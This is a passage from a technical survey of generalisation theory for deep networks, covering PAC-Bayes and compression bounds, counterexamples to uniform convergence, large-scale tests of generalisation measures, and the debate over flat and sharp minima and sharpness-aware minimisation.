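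Dziugaite and Roy first trained ordinary networks by stochastic gradient descent to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using 55,000 training images from MNIST. They then made Q a Gaussian with its own variance for each weight, starting at the trained network, and ran 200,000 further steps of gradient descent on the means and variances to lower the bound, trading training error against the divergence from the prior P. They centred P on the network's random initial weights, which is allowed because those weights do not depend on the data. This gave much better bounds than a prior centred on zero.

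| Network and labels | Parameters | Test error, original network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600, true | 0.47 million | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| Three hidden layers of 600, true | 1.19 million | 0.013 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200, true | 2.38 million | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| One hidden layer of 600, random | 0.47 million | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

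These were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. For the smallest network in the table, test error is at most 16.1% with probability 0.965, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. The best available upper limit on this network's VC dimension was 26 million. Storing its weights at 32 bits each takes 15 million bits, whereas a divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits. With random labels, the divergence is almost 40 times as large and the bound is necessarily vacuous.

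The bound is still nearly five times the randomised network's actual error. How loose it is depends partly on the form of the theorem. The square-root form above would give about 0.24 for the same network, whereas Dziugaite and Roy got 0.161 from a version that is tighter when training error is close to zero. They also suspected that the true divergence was smaller than the one they computed. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and their calculation still counts the change in weights towards the divergence.

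The guarantee covers the randomised network, which makes almost twice as many test errors as the original. The two networks are close in that the original weights are less extreme than a typical sample from Q, but this does not give a bound for the original network.

Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated an earlier norm-based bound, which sums the products of the weights along each path through the network. It became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before training error had fallen much below 50%. Strong regularisation could bring the bound below one, but the network then misclassified 20% to 30% of its training examples, and the bound was still no better than the error rate of guessing.

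### Compressing the trained network

A numerically optimised Q gives little idea of what makes the network generalise. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, made this complaint and looked for measurable properties instead. Their starting point is the finite-class bound. Suppose someone can replace a trained network f with a network g that has q parameters, each with r possible values, and whose outputs are within γ of f's on every training example. There are only r^q such networks, so with high probability

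test error of g ≤ (share of training examples on which f has margin at most γ) + O(√(q ln r / n))

A linear classifier shows why a large margin makes compression possible. Let its weight vector c have length one and its margin be γ. A random procedure replaces each weight cᵢ with γ²/(8cᵢ) with probability 8cᵢ²/γ², and with zero otherwise. Each weight keeps its value on average, and for any one input the errors mostly cancel, so the prediction stays the same with reasonable probability. The expected number of nonzero weights is 8/γ², which is 800 for a margin of 0.1, even if the original classifier had a million.

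For deep networks, Arora and colleagues used random projections. Before seeing the data, they fixed a set of random matrices with entries of +1 and −1. They then stored only the inner product of each layer's weight matrix with each random matrix, and reconstructed an approximate layer from these numbers. The resulting error behaves much like random noise. In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, they added noise to one layer's input. The noise was 10% as long as the input, and its relative effect shrank rapidly in the layers above. A bound based on the product of norms assumes that such errors grow as fast as possible.

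They quantify this resistance with a number called the layer cushion. If z is the input that layer i receives for some training example, the cushion μᵢ is the smallest value, over all training examples, of

‖Aᵢz‖ / (‖Aᵢ‖_F ‖z‖)

A layer with a large cushion passes on real inputs much more strongly than noise. A second cushion measures the same property across several layers. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a later layer's output with respect to an earlier layer's output, evaluated at each training input. The number of parameters the compressed network needs falls as the squares of these cushions rise. Cushions were larger in an AlexNet trained on true labels than in one trained on random labels.

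For VGG-19, the smallest of the earlier norm-based capacity terms was about 10¹⁵, so the bound would fall to one only with roughly that many training examples. The compression bound was many orders of magnitude smaller. The twelfth layer has 2.36 million parameters but an effective count of only 23,000. But the early layers hardly compressed at all. The sixth has 590,000 parameters and an effective count of 3.5 million, far more than the 50,000 training images. The bound is therefore still vacuous, even before including constants, logarithms and a factor for depth.

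The guarantee also covers only the compressed network, which could differ from the original on new data even if the two agree on the training data. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended it to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021). Wei and Ma had already obtained a bound for the original network in 2019 by a different method. Their complexity term uses the Jacobians between layers and the sizes of the hidden layers' outputs, all measured on the training data, instead of a product of worst-case norms. In the 20-layer example above, the Jacobian from input to output is the identity matrix at every positive input, while the product of norms is a million.

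Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes in 2019 and obtained non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet. Others later extended the approach to language models. With 1,000 categories, random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so a bound on ImageNet can be non-vacuous and still allow a very high error rate. Here too, the guarantee covers a compressed network rather than the original. Researchers have continued to look for bounds that apply to trained networks without modification, for example in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

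### Which parts are local

The two spectral bounds of 2017 take their margins from the training points, but their product of norms limits the network's sensitivity at every possible input. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) accordingly calls this product the global Lipschitz constant. Ren calls the norm and margin bounds of 2017 local on the grounds that they measure sensitivity near the training points, but that description fits the Jacobian-based bounds of 2018 and 2019 better.

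The proofs are even less local. Bartlett and colleagues first fix limits on the norms of each layer, without reference to any trained network. They then build a finite list of output patterns such that the outputs of every network within those limits, on the training inputs, are close to one of the patterns. The length of the list bounds the Rademacher complexity of this set of networks, which gives an ordinary uniform convergence bound for every network in the set.

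To cover all networks, they repeat this for an infinite sequence of increasing limits. They divide the permitted failure probability δ among these limits, as non-uniform bounds divide it among functions. After training, one measures the network's norms, finds the smallest set that contains the network and uses that set's bound. The trained network determines which bound applies, but that bound has to hold for the worst network in the set.

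Neyshabur and colleagues face the same difficulty with their prior. The right amount of noise depends on the trained network's norms, but the prior cannot depend on them, so they prove the bound for a grid of possible values and combine the results with a union bound. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, but its complexity term depends on the posterior and can be small for one network and large for another of the same size.

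Arora and colleagues describe their method as a step away from uniform convergence, since they never fix a class that contains the trained network. The compression step examines only that network and its training data. But the guarantee for the compressed network comes from counting all the compressed networks that the step could have produced.

None of these proofs uses the fact that gradient descent found the weights, so they would apply equally to a network with the same norms and margins whose weights were set by hand. Bartlett and colleagues note the lack of a proof that stochastic gradient descent finds networks with large margins.

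## Where uniform convergence fails, and which measures track test error, 2019 to 2024

The spectral bounds of 2017 shrink with more data only if the norms of the weights grow slowly. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how fast the norms grow. They trained five-layer ReLU networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

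As the number of training examples n grew, test error fell as n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4. As a result, the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues both rose as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds grew by a factor of 4.8. Even a bound based only on the number of parameters falls as 1/√n, however large it starts.

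The bounds also rose for narrower and wider networks, as n^0.94 at width 128 and n^0.79 at width 2,000. Replacing the margin of 10 with the median margin slowed the rise to n^0.48, but half the training examples then count as errors, so the bound is always above 0.5.

Batch size made more difference. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), while test error fell faster, as n^(−0.44). On a fixed training set of 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, which increases the norms without worsening the predictions.

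Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) listed five requirements for a satisfactory generalisation bound. It should be small, change with width and depth as test error does, apply to the network as trained, rise with the share of random labels, and fall with more data as fast as test error does. No bound they knew of met all five, and they then asked whether uniform convergence itself was the obstacle.

### A classifier that memorises noise

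Their main example is a linear classifier, simple enough to work through by hand. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is y·s, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and s is a fixed vector. The noise part z has D coordinates, each an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 1/D, so z has a length of about 1. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights for each training example. This gives

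signal weights = n·s, noise weights = Σ yᵢzᵢ

The score of an example is the classifier's output multiplied by the label, so a positive score means a correct answer. With 100 training examples and a million noise dimensions, we choose s so that the signal contributes n‖s‖² = 0.1 to every score.

The signal contributes 0.1 to a fresh example's score. The example's noise z is independent of the noise in the training set, so each of the 100 products zᵢ·z has mean zero and standard deviation 0.001, and their sum has standard deviation 0.01. The score is therefore about 0.1, give or take 0.01. The classifier makes a mistake only if the noise shifts the score by at least ten standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻²³.

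For a training example, one of those 100 products is the product of its noise with itself, which is about 1. Its score is about 1.1. Now reverse the sign of its noise and leave the signal and the label alone. That product becomes −1, and the score drops to about −0.9. The classifier gets essentially every fresh example right, and it gets every one of the 100 noise-flipped training examples wrong. (Nagarajan and Kolter use other constants, with 4 from the signal and 32 from an example's own noise, but the pattern is the same.)

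The flipped examples matter because the training set was exactly as likely to be the flipped set S′ as the original set S, since Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A two-sided uniform bound limits the absolute difference between training and test error for every function in a class, on all but a fraction δ of training sets. The good sets are those on which the bound holds. The bound is tightest when the class contains only the classifiers that training produces from good sets. Nearly all of these classifiers have a test error close to zero, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that their argument still works after removing any that do not.

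The chance that a randomly drawn training set S is not good is at most δ, and the same is true of S′ because it has the same distribution. So both are good with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half when δ is at most a quarter. When both are good, the classifier trained on S belongs to the class, and the bound has to hold for it on S′. Its error on S′ is 1 and its test error is almost 0, so the bound is almost 1.

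Every classifier has its own flipped set, so excluding sets like S′ would require fitting all of them within the single excluded fraction δ.

The margin bound for support vector machines is vacuous here, as the argument implies. The weight vector has length about 10.5, so the normalised margin is about 0.105, and the main term of the bound, 2/(0.105 × √100), is about 1.9. More data would not help, because in this set-up the length of the weight vector grows as √n and cancels the √n in the bound. Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter's result implies that no two-sided argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. They also show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, though normally one-sided, are nearly vacuous in this example.

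### Two spheres

The linear example has noise dimensions built in. For a more natural case, Nagarajan and Kolter placed one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1, both centred on the origin in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Because the points are spread uniformly over each sphere, the new dataset is as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 points, without having been trained to do so. Plots of two-dimensional slices show that this happens because the boundary between the classes bulges outward or inward around a training point, far enough to take in the nearest part of the other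 sphere. Around fresh points, the boundary is irregular but mostly stays between the spheres.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that, in large networks generally, stochastic gradient descent finds a function that is simple at a macroscopic level but has many microscopic fluctuations around the training points. The simplicity would explain why the network generalises, and the fluctuations would explain why uniform convergence fails. In the linear example, the signal weights correspond to the simple part and the noise weights to the fluctuations. The conjecture would also explain why the best bounds of 2017 and 2018 applied only to compressed or randomised networks, since compression and added noise may remove the fluctuations. The evidence comes from constructed data, and the results do not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

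### Comparing the network with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if one applies it to a different function. They pair the trained function h with a surrogate Q that behaves similarly but depends less closely on the training data. On average over training sets,

test(h) − train(h) = [test(h) − test(Q)] + [test(Q) − train(Q)] + [train(Q) − train(h)]

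Only the middle bracket needs a uniform bound. The last bracket is the increase in training error from using the surrogate, which will usually fit the training data less well because it discards some of the information in them.

One of their examples is a learner designed to fail on particular inputs. Each input is a string of, say, 100 bits, and its label depends on whether the ones outnumber the zeros. The learner labels every input correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training input, unless the flipped input is also in the training set. With 1,000 training examples, it is wrong on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. But it is wrong on essentially the whole set of flipped inputs, which is as likely to be drawn as a training set as the original, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before.

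For the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues redraw the first k bits of every training input at random each time they make a prediction. With k = 20, a fifth of each input, the surrogate's expected error on the set of opposites is about one in a million. Their theorem then bounds the original learner's expected test error by about 0.014, whereas the bound is vacuous without the redrawing.

Their other example is linear regression with noisy labels and more features than examples. The surrogate is the smallest-norm solution that fits the same inputs with noise-free labels. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's error on new data, and a separate calculation shows how much fitting the noise adds to that error. After Alexander Tsigler found an error in the paper, a corrected version proved this under a stricter condition. In both examples, someone who knows how the data were generated can work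 out what to leave out of the surrogate. Nobody has that knowledge for a network trained on photographs. Negrea and colleagues give a general recipe for building surrogates but do not apply it to such a network.

### Uniform convergence among interpolators

The flipped dataset is an example of low test error and high training error, but a guarantee of good performance only has to rule out low training error with high test error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover bounds that rule out only this second case, and reply that existing techniques in practice bound both cases.

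*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that the argument can't be extended to one-sided bounds. If every function that training produces has a test error below some value, then test error minus training error is also below that value for all of them, on any dataset. This is a valid one-sided uniform bound, but it doesn't explain generalisation, because stating it requires knowing the test errors. The question is whether a one-sided bound can be derived without them, from something measurable such as a norm.

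Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with a few useful features and a very large number of weak "junk" features unrelated to the label. The labels contain random noise with variance σ², so no method can have an expected squared error below σ². The smallest-norm solution that fits the noisy training labels exactly still approaches this minimum, but two-sided uniform convergence fails badly. Over all weight vectors up to the required norm, the largest gap between training and test error grows without limit as n increases. Over only the solutions that training produces, it is still at least 3σ². To see why, suppose there are no useful features. Reversing the sign of the junk features changes each training prediction from y to −y, so the squared error becomes (−y − y)² = 4y². This averages 4σ², which is 3σ² above the test error of σ².

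They then restricted the class to functions that fit the training set exactly, as theorists have long done for data without noise. The solution trained on S does not fit the flipped set S′, so it is excluded when the bound is computed on S′. Among exact solutions whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, the worst test error approaches α²σ². A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum can have an error at most 21% above the best achievable. In this setting, an exact fit and a small norm together guarantee a test error close to the best achievable, but neither is enough alone.

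Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in general. With high probability, every weight vector that fits the training data exactly and has a norm of at most B satisfies

test error ≤ (1 + γ) × B² E‖x‖² / n

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks to zero as n grows. To see what this gives, suppose that almost all of the solution's norm goes into fitting the noise. Koehler and colleagues show that, with enough weak directions in the data, the smallest norm that can do this satisfies B² ≈ σ²n / E‖x‖². Putting that into the bound gives σ², the best achievable error.

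The constant in front has to be 1 for this to work, because a bound of 2σ² would not show whether fitting the noise did any harm. A 2010 theorem of the same form had a factor of 200,000 log³ n. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the tight version should hold only for Gaussian data, but they prove it only for linear models with Gaussian data.

### What the trained model cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, agree that Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out only two-sided uniform convergence. Their own negative result applies to guarantees of good performance, however they are proved. It covers any bound computed from the trained model, the number of examples n and the confidence level, provided the bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and does not get much worse when a little more data arrives.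 For the smallest-norm solution in linear regression, they prove that every such bound is very loose on some ordinary-looking distributions. On these, the excess error (test error minus the best achievable) shrinks as 1/√n, but for most values of n the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, every input is a fresh draw from a Gaussian distribution, so a test point is never close to a training point and the memorised noise does little harm. In the second, all training and test inputs come from a finite list only a few times longer than the training set. A test point is then quite likely to be one that the model saw in training, and the model will repeat that point's noisy label, so its excess error stays above a constant. Bartlett and Long construct the two situations so that the trained models have the same distribution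 in both. A bound that depends only on the model must therefore be wrong in the second situation if it is small in the first.

Koehler and colleagues answer that this does not contradict their theorem, because the excluded bounds may not use the training error. That restriction matters because, when inputs come from a finite list as in the construction, the same input can appear twice with different labels, and no function fits both. The training error is then above zero, whereas with fresh Gaussian inputs it is exactly zero. Koehler and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs, which excludes the finite list. That is a strong assumption, and Bartlett and Long's result suggests that some knowledge of the data beyond the trained model is unavoidable.

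### What was proved about deep networks

Later accounts often overstate the 2019 result. For example, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. Nagarajan and Kolter's proofs cover two-sided bounds for a linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, both on constructed data. For the ReLU network on the spheres, their argument relies on an experiment. For networks trained on ordinary data, their claim is a conjecture, and they use the phrase "may be unable" in their title.

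The reason Leroux and colleagues give applies to the random-label experiments of 2016, but Nagarajan and Kolter had already excluded networks that memorise random labels, and every function left in their class had a low test error. Leroux and colleagues also define the gap in one direction only, a case the 2019 proof does not cover. Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bound of 2017 holds uniformly over posteriors, although only for randomised networks.

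Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) are more cautious in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They list negative and positive results and write that whether such explanations apply to practical networks "remains unclear after much investigation".

The newer bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey replace the fixed set with the parameters that training passes through on the dataset at hand. Most of them have roughly the form

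largest gap along the path ≲ √((complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here the path that training takes on S only has to satisfy the bound on S, so the flipped set S′ no longer causes a direct contradiction. The difficulty is now in the second term, which measures how much information the path contains about S. Nobody can calculate this term for the optimisers people use in practice. Work from 2026 replaces it with an assumption that changing a few training examples changes the path only slightly, but that assumption needs its own justification.

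### Ranking networks by their measures

Even a vacuous bound might contain a quantity that rises and falls with test error. Earlier papers had usually tested such measures on a handful of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeated runs and a second dataset of photographed house numbers brought the total above 10,000.

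They trained the networks to the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss would have predicted which networks generalised better. Almost all of the networks got more than 99% of the training examples right, so ranking them by generalisation gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

Their first score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks agrees if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap. The score is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0.

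This score can be misleadingly high for a measure that tracks only one setting. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that tracks depth perfectly and is otherwise random. It would score 0.362 because depth has a large effect on the gap. They therefore added a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. It calculates τ within each such group, averages the results for each of the seven settings, and then averages across the settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

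| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
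| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound did worst among these, with a τ of −0.537, which means it ordered about 77% of pairs the wrong way. Much of this comes from depth, where its correlation was −0.908. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, while the product of norms gains a factor with every layer. Distance from the initial weights also correlated negatively with the gap, although some theories predict that solutions closer to the starting point generalise better.

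Measures of sharpness, here meaning how little the weights have to change before training error exceeds 10%, gave the best results. The version that scales each change to the size of the weight ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. On the second score it did slightly better than the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added. It was weakest on dropout, where its correlation was 0.148. The sharpness bound is always larger than the PAC-Bayes bound but ranked networks better, so a tighter bound does not necessarily better predict which network will do well.

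Jiang and colleagues were looking for causes of generalisation, but they call their scoring only a small step towards finding them. Changing the learning rate, for instance, could alter both the sharpness and the gap without one affecting the other. They also measured how much information each quantity carries about the gap once the values of one or two settings are known. The spectral bound did better than the other norms on this test because the test ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative. The bound does correlate with the gap, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

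### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results over different kinds of change. A measure that is right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth still has a good average, which hides the failure. They argued that a theory that claims to explain generalisation should not fail completely when a network's width changes, however well it does on other changes.

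They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. Across more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, they checked whether each of 24 measures predicted if the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. They then scored each measure by its error rate on the change of settings where it did worst.

Every measure, including those that did well on average, was wrong 100% of the time in at least one environment. Judging a measure by its worst environment is a severe standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as the start of the evaluation. When they varied one setting at a time, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter's bounds rose with more data when they trained on one example at a time but fell with more data when they used larger batches, so the two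 results need not conflict. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any measure, although some based on PAC-Bayes worked in a large share of the environments.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show why a valid bound can still fail such tests. Its bound depends on the norm of the learned weights, but rescaling the weights after training changes no prediction, so the norm cannot cause the low error. The norm is informative only because of how the training algorithm sets it, and it may no longer indicate test error if the algorithm changes. Such a bound can still explain generalisation over a stated, limited range of conditions.

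### Limits on tightness

These failures could mean that theorists have not yet found the right measure. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Gastpar and colleagues, examines how tight generalisation bounds can be. Its title is a reply to that of Jiang and colleagues' paper. Ebtekar and colleagues count the 2023 paper among the negative results.

A thought experiment shows where a limit can come from. Suppose a model can represent any assignment of ten labels to a huge set of inputs. In the first case, the true labels are all random, and training picks a random function from those that fit the training set. That function is wrong on about 90% of new inputs. In the second case, a randomly chosen function produces the true labels, and training happens to return that same function, so it makes no errors.

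The training set and the trained function have the same joint distribution in both cases. A bound calculated from them alone must usually be at least about 0.9 to be valid in the first case, so it is too high by about 0.9 in the second. This argument has the same structure as Bartlett and Long's proof but is not restricted to linear regression.

The second algorithm is absurd, since it has the right answer built in. The argument shows that no formula based on the training set and the trained network can be tight for every algorithm and every distribution. It does not show that a bound must be loose for stochastic gradient descent on photographs. A bound can avoid the problem by being tight only for some combinations of data and algorithm, but then someone has to say which ones and why they include ordinary training.

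## Curvature of the loss around the trained network, 1997 to 2026

The sharpness measures that did best in the 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues build on the idea of a flat minimum, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber defined in 1997 as a large connected region of weights over which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that networks in such regions should generalise well.

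Their argument is based on description length. Suppose every weight lies between −1 and 1. If a weight can move by 0.1 in either direction without much effect on the training error, we can record it as one of ten values, which takes 3.3 bits. If it can move by only 0.001, we need a thousand values, or 10 bits. A million weights therefore take 3.3 million bits in the first case and 10 million in the second. As in the non-uniform bounds, a shorter description gives a better guarantee. The Gaussian PAC-Bayes penalty uses the same reasoning, since a flatter minimum tolerates more noise in the weights.

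### Large batches and sharp minima

The idea returned to prominence because practitioners had noticed that larger batches, which let more processors share the work of each training step, gave worse test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing 10% of the training set, each time until the loss stopped improving. Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they searched for the largest rise in loss within a small box around each solution, where every weight w could move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). Their sharpness score is the largest rise they found, divided by one plus the loss at the solution, as a percentage.

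| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness score, small batch | Sharpness score, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
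| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case. The loss around the large-batch solutions rose sharply in only about 5% of directions and was fairly flat in the rest. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so.

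This is a correlation across two training methods, and the larger rise in the score did not come with the larger loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the larger batch raised the deep network's score 107-fold and lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points, while the shallow network's score rose 25-fold and its accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Keskar and colleagues also found that data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued instead that large batches do worse because they allow fewer updates in the same number of passes over the data. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates can close the gap completely, and a suitable learning-rate schedule prevented any loss of accuracy on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images.

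### Two settings of one function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection, which a network with two weights is enough to show. Let its output be a·max(wx, 0), with both weights positive, and train it on a single example with input 1 and label 1. With the squared error, the loss is

L(w, a) = (wa − 1)²/2

Every pair with wa = 1 fits the example exactly. At such a point the second derivatives are a² with respect to w, w² with respect to a, and 1 for the mixed derivative. The Hessian therefore has the eigenvalues 0, along the curve wa = 1, and w² + a². The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), yet the two settings have the same test error because they give the same output for every input.

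The same trick works in any ReLU network, because multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some choice of α makes the sharpness as large as one likes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition fails in the opposite way. The region of nearly constant loss follows the whole curve of equivalent settings, so its volume is infinite and every minimum counts as equally flat. (The local learning coefficient, a later measure, instead uses the rate at which volume shrinks as the allowed loss falls.)

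The objection shows that sharp minima can generalise. It is weaker against the claim that very flat minima always generalise, because rescaling can raise the sharpness without limit but can lower it only so far. In the example, w² + a² is at least 2wa = 2, with equality at (1, 1). So each function has a flattest version, and one can still ask whether functions whose flattest versions are flatter generalise better.

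### Measures that ignore rescaling

One answer to Dinh and colleagues is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. It measures sharpness by letting each weight move in proportion to its own size. In the example, this means multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the two weights it corresponds to. All four entries become 1, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 everywhere on the curve, including at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) lists two other measures that rescaling does not change, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness.

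Meanwhile, practitioners had found that seeking flat regions improved test accuracy. Foret and colleagues developed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Each step moves a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes the gains from SAM and its variants as consistent across many architectures and datasets.

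Foret and colleagues motivated the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, which *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reproduces. Without its smaller terms, it is

test loss ≤ (highest training loss within ρ) + √( k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) / (n − 1) )

where k is the number of parameters. For ResNet-110, with 1.7 million parameters and 50,000 examples, the second term is below one only if the whole weight vector is shorter than about a sixth of ρ. A network with weights that small relative to the perturbation would be of no use, so the bound does not explain SAM's success.

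Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger and newer networks than earlier studies. One collection consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of dropout, weight decay and data augmentation. They compared only networks with the same architecture, measured on the same training points. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several settings, including tests on altered versions of the data, the sharper networks did consistently better.

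They also examined networks pretrained on images or text and then fine-tuned. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which correlated with lower test error in some experiments and higher test error in others. This would explain why sharpness predicted generalisation well in earlier comparisons on small convolutional networks but poorly in these experiments.

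One remaining defence is that adaptive sharpness does not correct for every symmetry of a transformer. An attention layer uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to compensate, without changing the layer's output. Rescaling individual weights covers only a small part of this freedom. According to *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers have recently argued that a meaningful measure for transformers must also remove these richer symmetries.

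### Flat solutions that memorise

Even the flattest solutions can generalise poorly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1, whose label is the product of the first two. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. When a network fits the training data exactly under the squared error, the trace is proportional to the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at each training input.

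For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases, this squared length is at least 2|yᵢ|√(‖xᵢ‖² + 1). This follows from the inequality in the two-weight example, w² + a² ≥ 2wa. A network that reaches this minimum at every training input is therefore as flat as any exact fit can be.

Two very different networks reach it. One has four active hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two input coordinates, and is correct on every input. The other has a separate hidden unit for each training example. This is possible because every input is a corner of a cube, so a unit can be active at one corner and off at all the others. This second network outputs zero for any input outside the training set, so with d = 30 and 100 training examples it gives the right answer on 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

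Wen and colleagues trained four kinds of small network on this task with SAM, using one example per step:

| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
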